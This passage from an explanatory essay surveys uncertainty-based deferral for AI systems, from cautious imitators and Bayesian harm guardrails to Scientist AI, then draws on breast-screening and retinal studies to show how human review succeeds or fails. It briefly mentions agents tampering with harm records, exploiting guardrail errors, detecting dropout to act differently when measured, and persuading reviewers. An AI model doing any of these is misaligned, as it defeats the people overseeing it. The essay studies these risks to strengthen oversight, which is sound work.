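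A hypothesis counts if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every more probable hypothesis. With α = 0.05, all three count. If the robot asks and the courier turns back, Bayes' rule changes the posteriors to about 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02, and C no longer counts. At the next gate like this one, the robot turns back 50% of the time, waits 20% and asks 30%.

Dropping C is a mistake if C is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true hypothesis stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability. If the table shows the priors, this lower bound is 92% if A is true but only 50% if C is. Raising the bound to 99% for a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 requires an α of 0.001.

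As long as the true hypothesis stays in the group, the robot can't choose an act on its own with a higher probability than the courier would, because the lowest probability in the group is never above the true one. Cohen and colleagues use this to close the loophole, and they summarize the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". With the cautious imitator as the base policy, an agent's KL penalty is at least as large as it would be with the real courier in that role. Anything the courier would never do then carries an infinite penalty.

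The robot also asks less and less. The sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over its whole life, has a finite bound:

(number of acts) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

With three acts, α = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the bound is about 756 billion, so the robot could ask at every step for 756 billion steps without exceeding it. This is a worst case, and the imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own test asked far less often. It learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million hypotheses about the human agent. It asked about 487 times in some 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, one of the hypotheses was exactly right, because the researchers had built the human agent to match it.

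The guarantee is useful for acts the person would never do, but it gives almost no assurance about acts the person would do rarely. A rare act can happen because the robot chooses it or because the robot asks and the person chooses it, and the small excess risk compounds over many steps. With the same α and w, the upper bound on an event's probability over a thousand steps drops below 100% only if the person would cause the event with a probability of less than about one in 10^395,000.

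### Treating the unprecedented as worthless

An imitator can't be much better than the person it copies. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), applied similar caution to an agent that seeks reward instead. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses about how the world works until they cover a chosen share β of the posterior, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It hands control to a mentor, a person or policy known to be safe, when it estimates from a sampled guess that the mentor would do substantially better than its own plan would in the worst case, or when every plan looks worthless in the worst case.

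The safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given unprecedented event, though the mentor might. This holds for any event that a program of limited running time could recognize, and nobody has to tell the agent which event to avoid.

The proof uses almost the same device as the loophole theorem. For any such event, the agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens, after which all reward stops forever. Since the event has never happened, no data count against the twin. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the worlds the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The reward-seeking agent could act on a similar unfalsified hypothesis about a new situation, and this agent is deterred only because it has a different rule for acting on doubt.

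This guarantee is directly relevant to misalignment because it holds even if the reward is wrong. If the reward favours a disastrous plan that nobody has ever tried, the agent still has a reason to avoid it. The guarantee doesn't cover harms with a precedent. If a trading program's mentor has already manipulated the market, the theorem doesn't assure us that the program won't do the same.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 1% and its twin is a thousandth as probable. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause the event, its designers would have to cover 99.99999% of the posterior. Events that take longer to describe have less probable twins and require even greater coverage. Even so, Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its probability of asking falls to zero. Both results describe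 what happens as time goes to infinity, and the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

The decline in asking may remind readers of the problem of fully updated deference, in which a system stops deferring once it has learned enough. Here the system stops asking once it has learned to predict the world along its own path, but it remains cautious about new events.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

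*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference because it is so hard to compute. In the paper's model, a learner receives inputs one at a time, and each action it takes has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances, so a single terrible choice can bring it close to zero. The learner never observes the chances and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

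They first proved that asking doesn't help in general. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe over time, even if the mentor always avoids one. The proof divides the possible inputs into so many independent regions that the learner never asks about most of them and has to guess in those regions.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary learning. The second, which the paper calls local generalization, is that an action the mentor took on one input is nearly as safe on a similar input, with the loss in safety at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. The learner mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the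 mentor took the action the learner is about to take, and it also asks at random now and then. Both its rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's go to zero.

How quickly this happens depends on the number of features that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on requests over T steps grows as T^0.9 for two features and T^(41/42) for ten. Over a million steps, that is about 250,000 and 720,000 requests, respectively. A camera image has far more than ten features, so a practical system would need a compact description of its inputs in which similarity is a reliable guide to safety.

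That requirement brings back the CoinRun problem. If a description barely reflects the coin, a level with the coin moved looks familiar, and nothing prompts the learner to ask. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption is false here, but the developers might have no way of knowing that the assumption is false.

The model also leaves out actions that change which situations come next. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to environments where an agent's actions have permanent effects. They proved that the agent's average shortfall from the available reward and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero. They still assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations.

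### A cautious estimate of harm

Another way to use doubt is to leave the agent as it is and check each act it proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the committee votes on whether an act is harmful, the member with the correct theory may lose. If it always believes its most worried member, it never underestimates the harm but may block every act. They compromise by believing the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

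Suppose an agent proposes driving across a flooded road, and three theories with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the chance of harm at 1%, 5% and 60%. With a limit of 10%, the choice of rule decides the outcome:

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by posterior | 8.1% | Allow |
| Theory with the highest posterior × harm | 60% | Block |
| Highest harm among leading theories, α = 0.05 | 60% | Block |
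| Highest harm among leading theories, α = 0.2 | 5% | Allow |

If the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, the second rule is guaranteed never to underestimate the true harm after enough data. An agent's own actions usually change the data it receives, so the guarantee for the rule with α is more realistic. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's estimate is at least the true harm at every step.

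The researchers tested these rules on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. The agent wanted high payouts, so its goal conflicted with safety. It started by treating 1,024 possible settings of the machine as equally probable, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With a very low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, and the agent earned little. With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous arms. With an α in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theorem is correct, but in this test its protection greatly reduced the agent's reward, even though the set of hypotheses was tiny and included the truth.

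The limit on each action also has to account for repetition. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the record is accurate, but after a successful tampering the data would favour the wrong one. Like the pessimistic agent, a cautious guardrail keeps both theories in its leading group while the evidence can't separate them. If the correct theory classes tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. A guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions could let it through.

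### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's group has since built a broader proposal around such a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for developing Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The system could help researchers and also judge the actions that AI agents propose.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It describes a predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. First, the training data separate facts from reports, so the predictor treats a text in which someone claims X as evidence that the person made the claim, and leaves open whether X is true. Human expressions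 of ambition or self-preservation then become behaviour to explain rather than copy. The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

The system uses uncertainty to decide whether to act, through a guardrail that relies on the same predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm and how likely the same harm would be without it. If release adds too much risk, as it would with a 30% chance of harm, the system withholds the figure.

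The safety case bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure either.

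Its argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needed the predictor to underestimate the risk on 30 separate questions, and each error had an independent chance of one half, all 30 would occur together about once in a billion times. But the errors may not be independent, since one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could lower all 30 estimates. If the network acquired that belief through a flaw in its training, R could be much larger than this calculation suggests. If the belief follows correctly from misleading data, the safety case doesn't cover it, because that case measures safety relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. This design therefore misses a shared error in the evidence, as an ensemble does.

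Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also exclude human misuse, honest mistakes from a lack of data, interactions between several predictors, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion may prove important. In an interview recorded in April (Wiblin, 2026), Bengio said the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. The July safety case doesn't establish that, and LawZero is still working on it.

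So far LawZero has mainly published theory. The safety case lists requirements for sorting facts from reports but gives no finished algorithm, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test its assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing quickly.

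In one experimental study on LawZero's research page, researchers masked parts of a language model's activations, as dropout does, while the model read a particular sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. A model that can detect dropout could in principle behave differently while someone uses dropout to measure its uncertainty, though the study didn't test this.

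### Whether the assumptions can hold

The designs differ in what stops them and in what their guarantees take for granted:

| Design | When it asks or abstains | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) | Leading hypotheses about the mentor disagree | The mentor's true policy is a hypothesis, and α is far below its prior |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's worst case | The true world is a hypothesis, and so is its twin for each event to avoid |
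| Distance-based learner (Plaut, Zhu and Russell) | The input is unlike those it has asked about | Similar inputs call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy is learnable |
| Bayesian harm bound (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues) | A plausible theory predicts too much harm | The true theory has enough prior weight, and the theories can express harm |
| Scientist AI (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) | Releasing an answer adds too much predicted risk | The posterior recognizes the danger, and dangerous predictors are rare |

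In theory, the cautious imitator solves the moved-coin problem. Suppose its hypotheses about the mentor include "run right" and "get the coin". They make the same predictions throughout training, so with a small enough α both stay in the leading group. On the first level where the coin is somewhere else, they predict different actions. This uncertainty about the goal leads the agent to ask the mentor for help before it passes the coin.

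This works only if "get the coin" is among the system's hypotheses. In Trinh and colleagues' mentor study, the coin apparently influenced the agents too little to affect any measure of their own uncertainty. Taking the lowest probability also doesn't help against a shared error. If A, B and C all gave forcing the gate a probability of 0.9, the cautious robot would force it nine times in ten.

Designers can ensure that the true policy is included by considering every program, but it may then have a tiny prior. A policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts with a probability of about one in 10^301, and α has to be smaller still. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the data raise the probability of the true policy. This works well if rival policies soon make different predictions, but if they differ from the true policy only in rare situations,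 they lose probability one at a time and the true policy gains it slowly.

Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to approximate the cautious imitator, so they couldn't test it on a language model. The obvious substitute is an ensemble in which each member serves as a hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities. An ensemble of five CoinRun agents that all run right would not cover them.

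Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to speed up the calculation by training a neural network to estimate the posterior. But the network would make errors that the theorem doesn't allow for, and an agent rewarded for getting its actions approved might learn to find them. The researchers list this as an open problem. A guardrail that has to search for the most worrying plausible theory before every action is also much harder to approximate than one that averages over plausible theories.

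Harm is hardest to define in the designs that predict it. The Bayesian harm bound needs theories, and preferably data, that connect acts to harm, and the Scientist AI guardrail needs its designers to describe harmful outcomes in advance. Both proposals would describe harm in natural language and treat the ambiguity of that language as further uncertainty. This seems reasonable for an explosion or a deadly toxin, but it is less clear what evidence would show whether a persuasive answer had manipulated someone.

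The designs with a mentor trust a person instead of defining harm, so their guarantees are only relative to how safe that person is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance is also about 5%. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for purposes where no mentor is safe enough. Cohen and Hutter point out that even a mentor who would never cause a disaster may fail to recognize the steps that lead to one. Such a mentor is safe to copy, but might still approve a disastrous plan that the system proposed.

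## Checking what happens to the cases handed to people

Every design that asks for help needs someone who will give a better answer than the system would have given alone. The harm that remains after review has two parts:

remaining harm = harmful cases never flagged + flagged harmful cases the reviewer misses

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers have time to check 300.

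| Harmful actions among the 300 flagged | Share the reviewer misses | Never flagged | Missed in review | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| 60 | 50% | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 (flags unrelated to harm) | 10% | 97 | 0.3 | about 97 |
| 0 (the system is sure of every harmful action) | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If a system flags 300 of its 10,000 actions for review, and those include 60 of the 100 harmful ones, the other 40 remain however good the reviewer is. Flags unrelated to harm would include about 3 harmful actions, because they cover 3% of all actions. A system with high confidence in a wrong goal can flag even fewer, because its uncertainty is about other things.

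The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers can add. When a person's decision replaces the system's, the person can turn a right decision into a wrong one. If 240 of the 300 flagged actions are harmless and the reviewer wrongly reverses 5% of those, causing harm each time, that adds 12 harms to the 46.

### Retinal scans and the errors that leave with them

The best evidence on deferral comes from medicine, where doctors can often establish later who was right. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested something close to Gal's example of the specialist and the scan. They trained a network on 35,126 photographs of retinas to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They then used dropout to estimate the uncertainty of the network's prediction for each test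 photograph, and set aside the photographs with the highest uncertainty, as if referring them to a doctor.

The network was right on about 87% of the test photographs. When the researchers referred the most uncertain 20%, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90%. Referring a random 20% instead left accuracy at 87%. Uncertainty-based referral also improved performance on 1,200 photographs from a separate collection.

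These figures cover only the photographs the network kept, but we can use them to estimate its accuracy on the rest. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network gets about 130 wrong. If it keeps 800 and is right on 90% of them, it makes 80 errors there, so the 200 it refers contain about 50 errors, which means it was right on roughly 75% of them. If a doctor is right on 95% of those 200, the total falls to 90 errors, but if the doctor is right on only 75%, it stays at 130.

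No doctor read the referred photographs in this study. Doctors would probably be less accurate on them than on ordinary scans, since, as Leibig and colleagues note, some images are hard for both clinicians and networks.

Gal's group later built a harder version of the test. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on scans from the United States and tested them on scans from India, which came from different patients and cameras. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the scans the networks kept. The AUROC here measures how well a network ranks eyes with sight-threatening disease above eyes without it.

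| Scans | Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| United States | Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| India | Dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| India | Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| India | Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

(Mean-field networks use a cheap approximation to the posterior that treats each weight as independent of the others.)

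Before referral, the networks had a higher AUROC on the Indian scans than on the American ones. A hospital that checked only this figure would have had no warning that referral would go wrong. Accuracy held up better than the AUROC. With dropout, it rose from 86.8% to 88.1% when half the Indian scans were referred, so referral still caught some errors. The gain was much smaller than on the American scans, where accuracy rose from 90.9% to 97.4%.

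Band and colleagues also trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Referral worked as intended in this test, and dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining scans once it had referred about half. But three of the other methods, including an ordinary single network, made many errors with low uncertainty. In some of these errors, the networks confidently classified diseased eyes as healthy, so no specialist would have seen those scans.

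### Deferring where the person is likelier to be right

An uncertainty threshold doesn't account for whether the person will do better than the model. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, estimates this directly. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

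CoDoC learns from past cases where the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are all known. At each score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right, smoothing the estimates because there are few cases of disease. It defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. The developers choose how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

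Suppose at a score of 0.3 the AI is right 80% of the time and clinicians 90%, while at 0.5 the AI is right 60% of the time and clinicians 55%. An uncertainty threshold would hand the cases at 0.5 to clinicians first. CoDoC would leave those to the AI and hand over the cases at 0.3.

The researchers tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women from the British breast-screening programme, where two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process only for selected cases, it found as many cancers, while the number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

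In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and defer to the radiologists in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then it gained almost nothing, so those two systems' confidence scores could not be used to pick out a useful set of cases for the radiologists.

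These were simulations using decisions that clinicians had already made. The clinicians had read an ordinary mix of cases, without knowing that an AI was uncertain about some of them. A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases all day might be more alert or more tired.

### Screening programmes since 2025

Several large studies have since tested AI in breast screening with live readers. The systems sort mammograms by how suspicious they look rather than by epistemic uncertainty, but the same question arises of which cases people should examine and how carefully.

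The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a process in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. About 90% of examinations in the AI group had only one reader, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They are the closest measure of remaining harm in screening, because they include both the cancers the AI considered low-risk and those the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The difference could be due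 to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18% with 95% confidence. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms.

A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations with no human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) applied both this process and standard double reading to 31,301 women. About 70% of examinations fell into the low-risk group, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the number of women called back rose by 14.8%, so some of the effort saved on reading scans went into further tests.

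The largest of these studies, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed about 462,000 women screened in ordinary practice at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, which tagged unsuspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women.

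Radiologists made good use of the alerts as a second opinion. They saw 2,233 alerts, all on cases where a radiologist had already decided that nothing was wrong, and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Finding out how many cancers radiologists dismissed twice among the other 1,156 would take years of follow-up.

### Overruling a correct warning

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. When a case needed arbitration under the centre's rules, usually because the first reader and the AI disagreed, a pair of professionals examined it and decided whether to call the woman back. In all, 22 readers judged 8,732 cases, so the researchers could measure performance on the referred cases themselves.

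The overall result was good. The process with AI performed about as well as two human readers, and arbitration removed nearly 3,900 false alarms. But it also removed most of the AI's early warnings. The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they knew which women later developed cancer:

| | Flagged by the AI or first reader | Still flagged after arbitration | Same process with two human readers |
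|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of them. In 36 of these cases, the AI was right to flag the woman for recall but had marked the wrong place, so its mark gave the arbitrators no good reason to agree. In another 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed the warning.

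Not all of these should be counted as mistakes. Arbitrators have to reject many false alarms, and an early tumour may look just like healthy tissue. Still, a warning is less useful when the reviewer has little reason to believe it. One possible remedy is to change the reviewer's instructions. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a panel of senior readers took a second look at women whom only the AI had flagged for recall, with instructions to act on subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

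### Over-trust, and confidence that misleads

Reviewers can also agree with a system too readily. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left untagged. The tag is partly meant to help radiologists read easy cases faster, but faster reading also gives them less chance to catch the AI's mistakes.

The study's figures allow a rough check for over-trust. In the group read with AI, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about 13 per 100,000. The software also classified the control group's examinations, without showing the results to anyone. Among the 107,164 it classified as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or about 23 per 100,000. The lower rate with AI is consistent with over-trust, but the counts are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read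 with AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Any loss from over-trust was also much smaller than the overall gain in detection.

A natural response to over-trust is to show reviewers a well-calibrated confidence score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this may not be enough, even for a perfectly rational reviewer. The problem arises when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. Take 200 patients whom both a doctor and an AI have assessed, with 50 patients in each combination:

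| | Doctor thinks illness less likely | Doctor thinks illness more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's confidence in illness: 40%** | 30 of 50 are ill | 10 of 50 are ill |
| **AI's confidence in illness: 60%** | 15 of 50 are ill | 45 of 50 are ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients it rates at 40% are ill and 60 of the 100 it rates at 60% are ill. The doctor's judgement is informative too. But when the doctor thinks illness less likely, a *higher* score from the AI means that the patient is *less* likely to be ill. The best policy is to treat the patients in the top left and bottom right cells, which is the right decision for 150 of the 200. No sensible doctor would discover this policy, because it means that when the doctor thinks illness less likely, patients the AI rates at 40% get treatment and those it rates at 60% don't. A doctor who takes higher confidence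 as a stronger reason to treat can get at most 140 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for cases in which the person has low, medium and high confidence. This requires the person to give an opinion before seeing the AI's. They also analyzed about 15,000 judgements by 471 people in an existing dataset. Each person answered, saw a classifier's confidence and could then revise the answer. The scores below are AUROC values, in percent:

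| Task | Classifier alone | Person alone | Person who has seen the classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 86.7 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 89.9 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Recognizing a US city | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| Guessing whether someone earns over $50,000 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 79.9 |

The classifier's advice helped people in every task, but people and the classifier together beat the classifier alone only at recognizing cities, and only slightly. The two kinds of confidence also conflicted least in that task, as the theory predicts. Four tasks are too few to establish the link, and the researchers did not test whether changing the scores within one task would improve decisions.

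### Reviewers with too little time

With a stricter threshold, reviewers have more cases to check in the same number of hours. Suppose the 300 reviews take ten hours, or two minutes each. Suppose the developers then double the number of flags, so that 75 harmful actions are flagged instead of 60, but each review gets only one minute and the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The 25 unflagged harmful actions and the 22.5 that reviewers miss add up to 47.5, slightly more than the original 46.

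In the London study, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The increase was larger at the first centre because it had previously arbitrated only disagreements, whereas the second arbitrated every proposal to call a woman back. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But the people who arbitrate may not be the ones whose time the AI saves.

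Developers can also misjudge the workload because the same threshold can send a different number of cases to people after deployment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography system at 12 sites had to reset its thresholds because the incoming data differed from the earlier data.

Waiting times grow much faster than the workload once reviewers are nearly at capacity. Suppose one reviewer can handle 30 cases an hour on average, with cases arriving at random and taking varying times. In the standard queueing model, the average wait is:

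| Cases arriving per hour | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 58 minutes |

An hour's delay in review makes no difference for a mammogram, but it can for an AI agent if the action doesn't wait too. If 20 of the 60 flagged harmful actions take effect before anyone looks at them, and the reviewer misses 10% of the rest, 64 harmful actions get through instead of 46. These are the 40 that were never flagged, the 20 reviewed too late and the 4 the reviewer missed. Holding every flagged action until someone approves it avoids the extra harm, as long as doing nothing is safe. An agent can usually leave an email unsent for an hour, but a car can't stop in the middle of a motorway while its passenger decides what to do.

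Where holding an action is impractical, developers can make it reversible, for instance by moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. This helps only if someone notices the mistake before the recovery period ends.

### Judging a system that knows more than the reviewer

Several of these results come from reviewers who were weaker than the system they were checking. The radiologists in Bangladesh could add nothing to the two best tuberculosis systems, and people who saw the classifiers' confidence mostly did worse than the classifiers. The London arbitrators dismissed warnings about cancers they could not see. In the off-switch game, a fairly confident system also does better acting alone unless the person rarely makes mistakes.

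Assistance can narrow the gap. The German alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers, partly because the AI marked a place on the image where the radiologist could look again. This kind of assistance works best when a problem is hard to find but easy to check once pointed out.

Debate is a proposal for extending this to harder questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. The judge only has to recognize a flaw in a plan after an opponent has described it. If an agent proposed changes to a hospital's software, for example, its opponent could point to the one line that would disable the alarms. But the method needs an opponent that finds the flaw and reveals it. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw, and if both have the same unintended goal, neither has a reason to reveal it. The judge must also be able to check the decisive point, which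 the London arbitrators often could not do even when the AI had marked the right place.

A test of debate or any other assistance should therefore compare the reviewer's miss rate with and without that help, on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the reviewer can't easily work out. Some of the assistants should argue for the wrong answer, because otherwise a reviewer who simply believes the assistant will appear to judge very well.

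Unlike a mammogram, a misaligned system might try to persuade the person reviewing the case. Reviewers shouldn't rely on the system's own explanation, because training on human ratings can make systems more convincing without making them more correct, as the *International AI Safety Report* noted. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute.

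Even an expert, honest reviewer can fail by answering the wrong question, like the dispatcher who checks only the junction. A request for review should include the action's goal and its consequences. Ideally, this information should come from a source other than the system under review.

### What an assessor should measure

Assessors should measure the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases. In the retinal example, a doctor who is right on 95% of all scans might be right on only 80% of those hardest for the network, and referral would then avoid 10 errors per 1,000 scans instead of 40. Assessors need to count both the harmful actions that reviewers approve and the correct ones that they reverse.

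If harmful cases are rare or slow to come to light, assessors can mix in cases whose answers they already know. They need a fair number of these, because a reviewer who misses 3 of 30 planted cases could have a true miss rate from about 2% to 27%. Giving some reviewers the same cases without the system's recommendation would show how much the recommendation changes reviewers' decisions, and in which direction.

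Reviewers' workload during the busiest hours matters more than the daily average, because that is when queues form and reviewers hurry. Assessors should record the time spent on each review and check whether accuracy falls late in a shift or after a long run of harmless cases. They should also measure the delay between the system raising a flag and the decision taking effect, and compare it with the time left before the action becomes irreversible.

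Finally, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases the system was confident about. The German radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations tagged normal only because they still read all of them. In the example at the start, 40 of the 9,700 unflagged actions are harmful. A random sample of 300 unflagged actions would include none of the 40 about 28% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time for a sample of 1,000.

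The people who check this sample need more time and information than the ordinary reviewers. If they miss half of the harmful actions they see, the chance that a sample of 1,000 appears to contain none rises from about 1% to 12%. Where possible, they should check what happened afterwards, as the breast-screening studies did by following women for years. For a system that confidently pursues the wrong goal, this sample may be the only part of the assessment that includes the harmful actions.
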